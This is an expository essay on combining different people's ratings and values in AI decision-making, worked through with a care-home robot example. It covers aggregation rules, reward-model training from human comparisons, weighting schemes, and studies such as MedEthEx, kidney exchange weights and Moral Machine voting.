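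Whether or not the designer resolves this, Harsanyi's argument covers only numbers that come from choices between gambles. When the patient rated the robot's options out of 10, he gave "ask again in an hour" a 5, but his choices in the standard gamble gave it a utility of 0.8. The theorem is an argument for adding the 0.8, but not the 5, to a nurse's utility obtained from the same kind of gamble.

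### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives* notes that the result fails if each source has its own. In a care home, the sources will usually have different probabilities.

Suppose a doctor offers the patient a new heart tablet. If it acts strongly, it will protect his heart but make him too drowsy for his card game. The nurse rates that outcome 1 and the patient rates it 0. If it acts weakly, the nurse rates the outcome 0 and the patient rates it 1. Both rate his present tablet 0.6. The nurse thinks the new tablet has a 0.8 probability of acting strongly, and the patient thinks it is only 0.2. Each therefore gives the new tablet an expected utility of 0.8 and prefers it.

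The robot has to use some probability of its own, p. The new tablet is then worth p to the nurse and 1 − p to the patient, for a total of 1 whatever p is. The present tablet's total is 1.2, so with equal weights the robot must reject the new tablet, even though both the nurse and the patient prefer it.

Other weights would avoid the conflict in this case, but not in every case. Economists have since proved that, in general, when sources differ in both values and probabilities, a robot that maximises expected utility can respect every unanimous preference only by adopting all of one source's values and probabilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes work on weaker unanimity conditions, one of which requires each probability the planner considers to be a weighted average of the sources' probabilities.

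I don't think the robot should defer to this kind of agreement. The nurse and the patient both want the new tablet only because each expects the other to be disappointed. A designer can avoid the problem by asking them to rate outcomes, using the best available evidence to estimate the probabilities separately, and sharing the estimates with both of them.

### Several values and one judge

A designer may also want to add ratings that come from one person. The singer considering an operation could rate her freedom from pain and her voice separately, and the robot could weight and add the two numbers. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book, covers when this is legitimate. Its theorems are different from Harsanyi's. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives* notes that machine learning papers occasionally cite a related class of theorems, based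 on axioms that originated with the economist Gérard Debreu.

When there is no risk, the main condition for adding ratings is preferential independence, which means that how someone trades off some of the values must not depend on the levels of the others. A resident violates it if he prefers tea to wine when eating toast but wine to tea when eating roast beef. No rating for drinks alone could be right for him, so the robot can't plan his meals by adding a drink score to a food score. With three or more values, preferential independence and some technical conditions guarantee that an additive formula can rank the options correctly. With only two values, adding requires a further condition.

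When there is risk, the designer needs a stronger condition, additive independence. Someone's preferences between gambles must depend only on the probabilities for each value taken separately, and not on which levels occur together. Consider two gambles for the singer:

- an even chance of losing the pain and keeping her voice, or of keeping the pain and losing her voice;
- an even chance of losing the pain and her voice, or of keeping both.

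Each gamble gives her an even chance of being free of pain and an even chance of keeping her voice, so she would be indifferent between them if her utilities were additive.

But she wants to perform again, and for that she needs both her voice and freedom from pain. Suppose she gives 1 to having both, 0.2 to having either one alone and 0 to having neither. The gamble on both or neither is worth 0.5, and the gamble on one or the other is worth 0.2. No weights can reproduce these values, because freedom from pain and her voice would each need a weight of 0.2, and having both would then score 0.4 instead of 1.

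The designer can fix the formula by adding a term. If x is 1 when she is free of pain and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 when she keeps her voice and 0 otherwise, then 0.2x + 0.2y + 0.6xy gives all four of her ratings. Formulas of this type require only that her attitude to gambles on one value stays the same whatever the fixed level of the other. Values can also overlap instead of reinforcing each other. A resident with a working alarm button gains little safety from also having a phone by the bed, so adding separate scores for the two would overstate the phone's benefit.

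### A compromise that no weights can reach

Even if adding the ratings is legitimate, it can rule out an option that looks like a sensible compromise. On the 0-to-1 scale, the patient rates accepting his refusal (A) at 1, pressing him (B) at 0 and calling his son (D) at 0.5. The nurse rates the same three options at 0, 1 and 0. Suppose both now rate asking again in an hour (C) at 0.45.

Let the patient's weight be w and the nurse's 1 − w. A scores w, B scores 1 − w, and C scores 0.45 regardless of the weights. Since w and 1 − w sum to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so C always loses and no choice of weights will make the robot ask again. Yet C is in the Pareto set, meaning that no other option does better on one measure without doing worse on another, and it is the only option that neither source rates at or near the bottom.

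On a graph with the patient's rating on one axis and the nurse's on the other, A and B are at the ends of a diagonal line, and C is just below that line. Changing the weights tilts the lines that connect options with equal weighted totals, but either A or B always has a higher total than C, so the robot never chooses C.

Other rules treat C differently. One multiplies the ratings, and another compares options by the lower of their two ratings. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a source ranks below it and half a point for each option tied with it.

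| Option | Patient | Nurse | Sum, equal weights | Product | Lower rating | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accept | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| B: press | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C: ask again | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 3 |
| D: call son | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

A defender of the sum has a good argument against insisting on the compromise, C. If the robot tosses a coin between A and B, the patient and the nurse each have an expected utility of 0.5, which is more than the 0.45 they each get from C. Both would therefore choose the coin toss over C.

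This answer works if the ratings come from choices between gambles, because a rating of 0.45 then means each person would prefer the coin flip to C. If they rated C by marking 0.45 on a line, we can't tell whether they would. Before a designer rejects adding for ignoring compromises, she should check how she measured the ratings.

### What the other rules need to know

The product rule is named after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. For each option, the rule multiplies together each person's gain in utility over what she would get if the parties failed to agree, and the option with the largest product is chosen. A designer can give a source more weight by raising its gain to a higher power.

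Changing the units of one person's ratings doesn't affect the order this rule produces. If the patient's ratings ran to 20 instead of 1, every product would be 20 times as large. But moving the zero can change which option wins. With 10 added to every rating, A and B score 11 × 10 = 110 and C scores 10.45 × 10.45, about 109.2, so C loses. The designer therefore has to set the zero by deciding what happens without an agreement, which is a moral choice. If the robot would accept the patient's refusal, he already has his favourite outcome, so no option offers gains to both sides and the refusal stands. Setting the zero at the bottom of each person's scale, as in the table, removes that protection and gives any source a different kind of veto, because rating an option 0 makes its product 0.

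Maximin chooses the option whose lowest rating is highest. As in Sen's framework, it needs comparable levels but no common unit. It also ignores every rating except each option's lowest. It would choose C, with its two ratings of 0.45, over an option with ratings of 0.44 and 1, even though the other option is almost as good for one source and gives the other everything she wants.

The Borda count needs only rankings, so nobody has to compare how strongly the patient and the nurse feel, but it does need a good list of options. In the table, A wins by half a point. Suppose the designer adds C2, asking again in 65 minutes, which both sources rank just below C. The points are now 4.5 for A, 4 for B, 5 for C, 3 for C2 and 3.5 for D, so C wins and the robot asks again in an hour. Adding an option almost identical to C changed the decision, because both sources ranked C above it and so gave C two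 extra points. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of Arrow's conditions.

### What people and language models prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's judgments fit the sum or the product. They asked US adults on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to imagine advising a local health department. Each scenario had three equal groups and three proposals, and participants chose the "best compromise". In one example, the proposals lower the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

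| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two and the product favours proposal three. Other versions used waiting days, travel minutes or years of life. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which the proposal favoured by the sum had the largest area, a three-dimensional chart in which the one favoured by the product had the largest volume, or both charts. Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models, with written descriptions in place of the charts. For each condition, they collected 216 human responses to cases where the rules favour different proposals and 132 to cases where the rules favour the same one.

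| Who answered | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the option both rules favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no chart | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |
| People, with charts (range over three conditions) | 67–76% | 11–18% | 64–76% |
| GPT-4 (range over four conditions) | 83–93% | 0% | 40–65% |

The last column covers the cases where the rules agree. People preferred the product's option even when the only chart they saw was designed to display the sum. Without a chart, though, only 42 per cent chose the option that both rules favour, when guessing would give 33 per cent, so many probably struggled with the numbers.

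A June 2023 version of GPT-4 never chose the option that was best under the sum rule when the two rules disagreed. When they agreed, it chose the option that was best under both clearly more often than chance only if the prompt described the volume calculation. It could do both calculations when asked, so it was probably not using either rule consistently to decide what a good compromise is.

The main scenarios are also less varied than they look, because every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. With equal groups, the sum and the product can have different clear winners only when one proposal gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third, and another gives 51 to everyone. Someone who just likes equal shares would make the same choice there as someone who multiplies. Moore and colleagues did find the same tendency in a second set of scenarios, with outcomes drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101,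 and people preferred the product's option to maximin's where the two rules differed. The researchers also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. At most sizes of penalty, people preferred the product's option, but at two moderate settings the penalised sum and the product gave the same result in every scenario tested. The results are good evidence that people dislike the plain sum when it leaves one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence that they favour the product in particular.

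The choice of rule may not often matter. Moore and colleagues recast three existing collections of moral judgments as problems of merging ratings. Adding and multiplying the ratings gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists the values for and against an action, and in 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars. Moore and colleagues call these figures rough because they depend heavily on how one turns the data into utilities.

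### Many raters and one reward model

Companies that train language models merge people's judgments on a much larger scale, usually without presenting the result as a moral formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. The company uses these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each response a single score, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

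The standard method assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response y to response z is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it treats disagreement as noise around a single correct score. If raters want different things, however, fitting the scores also decides between them.

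Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another candidate picked at random. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation in this mathematics to much earlier work by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

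Suppose a response wins 70 per cent of its comparisons but the reward model predicts 60 per cent. Raising its reward would improve the fit, so at the best fit the predicted and actual rates are equal. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted rate, responses that win more often end up with higher rewards. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score.

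A Borda count can give a very different result from adding utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US award for students from low-income families. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 20 units, the average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so adding utilities favours including it. But four comparisons in five go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. In effect, the Borda count replaces each person's rating of a response with the share of other responses it beats, so a slight annoyance can count as much as a university education. This also limits the influence of people with extreme views, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

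The same thing happens when the ratings represent different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of cases, the one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4 per cent, and the one trained on both in 25.1 per cent. When they instead estimated a range of scores for each response and judged it by the low end, the combined model's figure fell to 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

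Borda count can also overrule a majority. If three raters rank the responses X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X, then X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2. Y wins although three of the five raters put X first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults that reward learning inherits. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable, which may be good compromises or merely bland. They also note that many companies reduce the raters' answers to a majority verdict on each pair before fitting the model. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win.

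Near-duplicates are a practical problem because a language model easily produces many paraphrases of one answer, and these can change the scores of all the other answers, as with the 65-minute option. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, but it requires a definition of "close".

Real reward models are also limited in the scores they can give, and this can cause a failure that no ordinary voting rule has. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and others that standard training can then give the lower reward to a response that every rater prefers. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, so a good overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports that Ge and colleagues also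 found a rule based on Copeland's that respects both unanimous and majority preferences with linear rewards. The 2026 paper itself studies what becomes possible after relaxing their linear model.

Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use a single score. It is named after Nash's work on games and is unrelated to the product of ratings. The company trains the model so that raters prefer its responses to any rival model's at least as often as the reverse. If raters prefer a walk to a bath, a bath to a nap and a nap to a walk by equal majorities, the trained model suggests each a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues compare the two approaches by how far the average utility can fall, in the worst case, below the best possible. When raters nearly always pick the response they like better, the guarantee for Nash learning is at least twice as good as for standard reward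 learning, and no method that uses the same comparisons can do noticeably better.

Better training cannot supply information that the comparisons leave out. Suppose one response gives every rater a utility of 2, and another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but if we take one rater from each half, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3, so a product rule prefers the first response. To apply such a rule, a company has to distinguish raters who are all indifferent from raters who are evenly split between strong opposing preferences. If each rater makes only one comparison, both groups produce the same data, with half the choices going each way. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell the groups apart, under fairly mild assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

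## How much weight each source should get

Suppose the designer of the care robot is satisfied with the 0-to-1 scale and goes back to the original ratings, in which the patient rates asking again in an hour (C) at 0.5 and the nurse rates it at 0.55. If the patient's ratings get weight w and the nurse's get 1 − w, the totals are w for accepting the refusal (A), 1 − w for pressing him (B), 0.55 − 0.05w for C and 0.5w for calling his son (D).

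C beats B when w is above 0.45/0.95 (about 0.474), and it beats A when w is below 0.55/1.05 (about 0.524). The robot therefore asks again only if the patient's weight is between those values. It accepts his refusal if the weight is higher and keeps pressing him if it is lower.

| Patient's weight | A: accept | B: press | C: ask again | D: call son | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5275 | 0.225 | B |
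| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.25 | C |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5225 | 0.275 | A |

One designer might give the patient 55 per cent of the weight because it is his body, and another might give the nurse 55 per cent because she knows the drug. Both would probably call their settings close to even, yet their robots would do opposite things. The range in which C wins is narrow because neither source rates C much above the midpoint. If the nurse rated C at 0.8, C would win whenever the patient's weight was between about 0.286 and 0.615, and many disagreements about the weights would not change the robot's choice. A designer should calculate these limits before arguing about the weights.

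### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three choices for anyone who builds a machine to follow society's views: whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them. Baum argues that builders cannot "let the AI figure it out", because any process for settling these questions must already have some participants and some rule. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

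His main example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. They save time by driving fast, but the pollution affects everyone else, including future generations. However carefully the builder balances the occupants' views, most of the people the car affects will have no say in how fast it drives. Children are another hard case, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15. In a care home, other residents may wait longer for help while the robot argues with one patient about his medicine.

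How a source's values are measured can matter as much as the weight they get, because people's views are not consistent. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car would learn to hurry if it recorded her driving, but to save energy if it gave her a questionnaire. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ranged from −6 per cent, which makes the future more valuable than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Some sources cannot answer, so somebody has to speak for them. If a son speaks for his father, who has dementia, and is also a source himself, he provides two sets of ratings in the sum.

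Baum discusses the combining rule using Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever wrote to it on Twitter. Because every message counted, a persistent minority taught it obscenities, and one vote per person might have worked better. A care robot that adjusted its weights after every conversation would similarly give more influence to a nurse who speaks to it many times a day than to a withdrawn patient who rarely does. But under one vote per person, a majority can override a minority's basic interests, and if AI systems ever had standing, someone could multiply the systems' votes by copying them.

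Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. One person may think nobody should ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. If a machine treats these views as infinitely strong, it cannot add them, and if it caps their strength, it misrepresents both people. A scale that stops at 1 similarly misrepresents a patient who regards a blood product as forbidden.

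### Equal shares, stakes, need and expertise

There are two common reasons for consulting many people. One is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and the other is that a crowd may find better answers than an individual. Baum notes a tension between them, because "better" requires a standard, and it would be circular to take that standard from the crowd. Fairness leads a designer towards equal weights, or towards weights based on stakes or need, whereas accuracy leads her towards expertise. (When the sources are moral theories, a weight may instead be a credence.)

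The best argument for equal weights is that anyone who wants more than an equal share must give the others a reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom Baum quotes, applied this to programmers, arguing that they have no prior claim to a larger vote than anyone else. The main objection is that the result depends on which sources are included. When the patient and the nurse each have a weight of one half, C has the highest total. If the designer adds a night nurse who gives the same ratings as her colleague, each source has a weight of one third, and the totals are 0.33 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.53 for C. The robot now keeps pressing the patient, although the designer can still say that she treated everyone equally.

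Weighting by stake avoids some of this, because the person who has to swallow the tablet gets more say than any number of staff. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. Suppose three residents would each gain 1 from louder television and a fourth, who has migraines, would lose 5. If each resident had one vote, they would choose the louder television by three to one, but if votes were proportional to stakes, they would reject it by five to three. Rejecting it also gives the higher total utility.

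Measuring how much each person has at stake requires the same comparison between people that the designer lacked when she normalized their ratings. Stake weights also make sense only for ratings that don't already reflect those stakes, because otherwise the stakes count twice. If a headache tablet would give Ann a gain of 6 and Ben a gain of 2, in a common unit, range normalization turns both gains into 1. Weights of 6 and 2 then restore the difference. But if the designer applies these weights to the original numbers, Ann's gain counts as 36 and Ben's as 4.

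Need is a separate reason for giving someone extra weight, since a person who is badly off may have little at stake in a particular decision. The argument for weighting by need is that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. This supports giving priority to low well-being, but attaching a weight to a person is a crude way to do that. If Carla gets double weight because she is in constant pain, she will keep it after her treatment succeeds unless someone changes the setting. A curve like Hibbard's, which gives less value to further gains as a person's well-being rises, adjusts automatically. Need also justifies extra weight only when people are rating what happens to themselves, so Carla's pain is no reason to give her more influence over Ann's bedtime.

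The case for weighting by reliability is strongest when the question has a checkable answer. Suppose the staff disagree about whether missing one dose will harm the patient, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The nurse is right nine times in ten, each care assistant is right six times in ten, and their errors are independent. The nurse's answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while each assistant's answer multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If five assistants disagree with her, they multiply the odds of the opposite answer by 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6, so she is still probably right. Six assistants multiply those odds by about 11.4, so she is probably wrong.

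Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into a weighted vote. Each source's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is about 2.20 for the nurse and 0.41 for an assistant. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that, under these assumptions, no other weights make the group right more often.

Nobody has a comparable record of how often the nurse is right about whether a patient's freedom matters more than his health. Turning to professional ethicists may not help, because Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, cite several studies in which ethicists' moral judgments were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. Expertise in facts doesn't carry over to moral questions either. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) remark in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that medical training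 does not seem especially helpful for judging how much it matters that a patient has small children. A designer who collects probabilities separately from ratings can use the nurse's knowledge without giving the nurse's moral views extra weight.

### Patients and the public

Patients have expertise that their doctors often lack, because they know what their condition is like. In several well-known studies, patients rated their condition higher than the public did. In 2003, Peter Ubel, a doctor who studies medical decisions, and his colleagues illustrated the gap with kidney dialysis, which the public valued at 0.39 and dialysis patients at 0.56. But Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference when they pooled the available studies in 2006, while Peeters and Stiggelbout found in 2010 that patients did give higher values overall.

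A higher rating from patients does not always favour spending more on them. Suppose a health service can pay for either a cure that gives one dialysis patient ten years in full health instead of ten on dialysis, or a drug that gives another patient ten extra years on dialysis.

| Whose ratings | Value of a year on dialysis | Cure | Ten extra years on dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.39 | 6.1 QALYs | 3.9 QALYs |
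| Patients | 0.56 | 4.4 QALYs | 5.6 QALYs |

The public rates the cure above the drug, but patients rate the drug higher. If the service combines the two sets of ratings, the drug scores higher once the patients' weight exceeds about 0.65.

One reason for the gap may be that healthy people underestimate how well patients adapt. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their moods on handheld computers at random moments for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy. This supports giving patients' ratings more weight. But in 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues found that people who had once had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, valued life with a colostomy less than current patients did. Former patients have lived both with and without the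 condition, so if experience qualifies someone to judge, their ratings are hard to ignore.

Health agencies disagree about whether to use the public's values or patients' values. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has patients describe their own health, then applies the public's values to those descriptions. Sweden's agency for pharmaceutical benefits has preferred values from people who have the condition. Supporters of public values argue that the public pays, and that people can judge priorities more impartially before they know which illness they will get. They also worry that some patients rate their lives highly only because they have stopped hoping for much. Supporters of patients' values reply that impartiality is of little use when people are wrong about what it is like to live with a treatment such as dialysis.

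These arguments are about different questions. It seems that people who have lived on dialysis, including former patients, should judge how good that life is. The public has a better claim to decide how much to spend on health or how far to favour the worst off. Choosing a single weight that gives a value between 0.39 and 0.56 doesn't answer either question.

### Importance and the range at stake

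When the ratings represent different values, designers often ask people how important each value is and use the answers as weights. This can give absurd results because importance depends on how much of each value is at stake.

Suppose a robot helps a nurse choose between two sleeping tablets. Patients on tablet P sleep four hours a night and have 1.0 falls per 1,000 nights. Patients on tablet Q sleep seven hours and have 1.1 falls. The robot rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1, so P gets 1 for safety and 0 for sleep, and Q gets the reverse. The nurse says safety is twice as important as sleep, so P scores 0.67 and Q scores 0.33. But the difference in safety is only one fall in 10,000 nights (about 27 years), and if asked, the nurse would say that avoiding it isn't worth losing three hours of sleep every night.

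Swing weighting, a standard method in decision analysis, asks about the actual range:

1. Describe an imaginary option that is worst on every measure, here four hours of sleep and 1.1 falls.
2. Ask which single improvement from worst to best would be the most valuable, and give that swing 100 points.
3. Ask how valuable each other swing is compared with it.
4. Divide each number of points by the total to get the weights.

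The nurse gives 100 points to the extra sleep and 10 to the reduction in falls. The weights are then about 0.91 and 0.09, and the robot recommends Q.

The weights have to change when the range changes. Suppose the robot also considers tablet R, which causes 3.1 falls per 1,000 nights and gives six hours of sleep. The range for falls is now 21 times as wide, so if the nurse values every reduction in risk at the same rate, the safety swing should get 210 points instead of 10. Q still wins with the new weights, as it should. With fixed importance weights of two-thirds and one-third, adding R would switch the recommendation from P to Q, because Q's safety score would rise from 0 to 0.95. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in experiments published in 1993 that people who give importance weights adjust them far too little when the ranges change.

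A fixed weight for a person can go wrong in the same way. If the robot rescales everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 1 for each decision, a nurse with 40 per cent of the weight has as much influence when the patient refuses a vitamin as when he refuses a heart drug. Swing weighting is harder to apply between people. The nurse could compare the swings in sleep and safety because both mattered to her, but weighing her swing against the patient's requires an interpersonal comparison of utility.

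### Dawes and equal weights

Evidence from psychology suggests that the exact weights may not matter much. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that a formula that gives several predictors equal weight often predicts an outcome surprisingly well. He first put the predictors on comparable scales and gave each a positive or negative sign according to the direction of its effect.

In one of his examples, the task was to predict how a university's staff would later rate its graduate students. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of only 0.19 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Equal weights on a few measures, such as test scores and previous grades, reached 0.48. Weights fitted to one group of students and tested on others reached only 0.38, because they partly reflected chance patterns in a small sample.

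This is a good reason to distrust finely tuned weights from a small survey when merging ratings. It also suggests that choosing the sources deserves more attention than making their weights more precise. But Dawes could compare each formula with what later happened to the students. We can't use later events to check whether the robot should have accepted the refusal, so nobody can show that equal weights made its decision more accurate.

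Equal weights also work well partly because useful predictors tend to be positively correlated. Students with high test scores usually have good grades too, so most sets of positive weights rank students in roughly the same order. The patient's and the nurse's ratings of the four options, by contrast, have a correlation of about −0.84. When sources disagree this strongly, small changes in the weights can reverse the decision, as the care robot table shows. Dawes's result is therefore most reassuring when the sources mostly agree, which is also when the choice of weights matters least.

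### Learning a principle from judged cases

A designer can infer the weights from people's judgments about cases instead of asking for the weights directly. The Andersons, who built Jeremy, did this in MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

MedEthEx uses three duties from a standard theory of medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. It scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from 2 to −2. The Andersons gave a learning program four cases with the answers they took to be the consensus among medical ethicists. They also gave it the same four cases with the actions reversed, as examples of wrong answers. The program started with a rule that ranked every action above every other, then added conditions until the rule fitted all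 the examples.

The resulting principle was that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The principle was learned from four of the 18 possible cases in which one action was better, and it gave the answer that the ethicists favoured in the other 14. The Andersons later used it in EthEl, a program that reminds elderly people to take medicine and decides when to report a refusal to an overseer.

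The principle contains no weights, but a weighted sum could reproduce it. Score the harm and the lost benefit each as 0, 1 or 2, and challenge the refusal when

1.1 × harm + 0.9 × lost benefit − 3.5 × autonomy

is greater than 1, where autonomy is 1 for a fully autonomous refusal and 0 otherwise. Mild harm scores 1.1, so it justifies a challenge to a refusal that is not fully autonomous. A mild loss of benefit scores 0.9 and does not. When the refusal is fully autonomous, even the worst case scores only 2.2 + 1.8 − 3.5 = 0.5. Weights of 5, 0.9 and 12 would give exactly the same answers, although they make harm more than five times as important as lost benefit instead of slightly more important. Judgments about which action is right can therefore leave the weights very loosely determined, and other weights could give different answers if the designer later introduced finer levels of harm.

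The Andersons' test shows that the program extended one body of opinion consistently, but the test did not compare that opinion with anything else. The Andersons chose medical ethics partly because its experts agree with each other more than most experts do. For the patient in the care home, though, the principle has a clear advantage over the merged ratings, because the robot accepts his refusal if it is fully autonomous, however high the nurse's rating.

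### Weights from a survey about kidneys

Freedman and colleagues learned weights from the public for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. These exchanges already use an algorithm to find a set of swaps with a high total weight, but a committee usually sets the weights by methods that outsiders find hard to follow.

The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients a kidney allocation policy morally ought or ought not to consider. Age came up most often, with 80 in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. They then asked 289 other people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. These facts combine into eight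 profiles, and each person judged all 28 pairs.

People chose the young, healthy light drinker in 94.0 per cent of the comparisons that included that profile, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4 per cent of its comparisons. The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which companies also use for reward models, but wrote it so that the ratio of two profiles' scores gives the odds of choosing one over the other. They set the top profile's score to 1. The next profile, a young light drinker with cancer, scored 0.236, and the lowest scored 0.003.

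These scores measure how predictably people choose one patient over another, not how much better it is to save one. If everybody preferred the younger of two patients, even slightly, the younger patient's score would be enormously higher. Freedman and colleagues say that although the top score is more than four times the second, this doesn't show that saving the first patient is more than four times as important. They use the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that help the maximum number of patients, because nobody in the survey compared saving two people with saving three.

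In 20 simulations, each covering five years, about 61.7 per cent of patients found a match with or without the weights. But with the weights, patients with the top profile found a match almost twice as often as those with the lowest. Nearly all the change affected patient–donor pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

The researchers then kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed, probably because most ties are between two individual patients, and that choice depends only on the order of their profiles. The size of the scores matters when the algorithm compares groups. Under the original scores, a pair of patients with the top and bottom profiles totals 1.003 and a pair who both have the second-best profile totals 0.472, so the algorithm prefers the first pair. Under the new scores, the totals are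 1.993 and 1.998, so it prefers the second. The finding doesn't do much to reassure the care robot's designer, because her weights decide every case, not just ties.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend these weights for real patients. Their participants came from an online marketplace and had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### A vote of 1.3 million people

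Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, learned weights for self-driving cars from 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people made on the Moral Machine website. Visitors to the site see a car with failed brakes and choose which of two groups it should spare. The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers, which cover whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each type, such as girls, athletes or dogs.

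For each person, the program finds the 23 weights that best explain the choices, assuming that the person scores an outcome by a weighted sum of its features, with some random variation. It then averages everyone's weights. If the car had no technical way to avoid a dilemma and the law did not settle it, the car would use these averages to score each available outcome and choose the one with the highest score. With this model, the Borda count, Copeland's rule and most other familiar voting rules select the same outcome, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them.

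The researchers tested the averaging by comparing its choices with those of a slower method that sampled rankings from the individual models and applied a Borda count. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. This shows that the average is a good summary of the individual models, but not that the models describe the people well. The researchers say they could not test that on these data because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would jointly choose.

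The learned weights may be unreliable because the average person made only 14 choices, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In a test on artificial voters with only ten weights each, the learned weights led to the right group decision 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 choices per voter.

Averaging people's weights equally also does not give them equal influence, because in this model someone who chooses very consistently gets larger weights than someone who wavers. If one person has a weight of 3 on some feature and two others each have −1, the average is about 0.33, so the car follows the first person's preference on that feature even though the other two disagree.

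### Popular bias, and "is" and "ought"

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques objects to using such data at all. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, she writes that the published results show people favouring the fit and wealthy and sacrificing the old, overweight or homeless. She thinks the website encouraged this, because people who must choose between a large woman and a fit man, knowing nothing else about them, can only choose arbitrarily or from prejudice.

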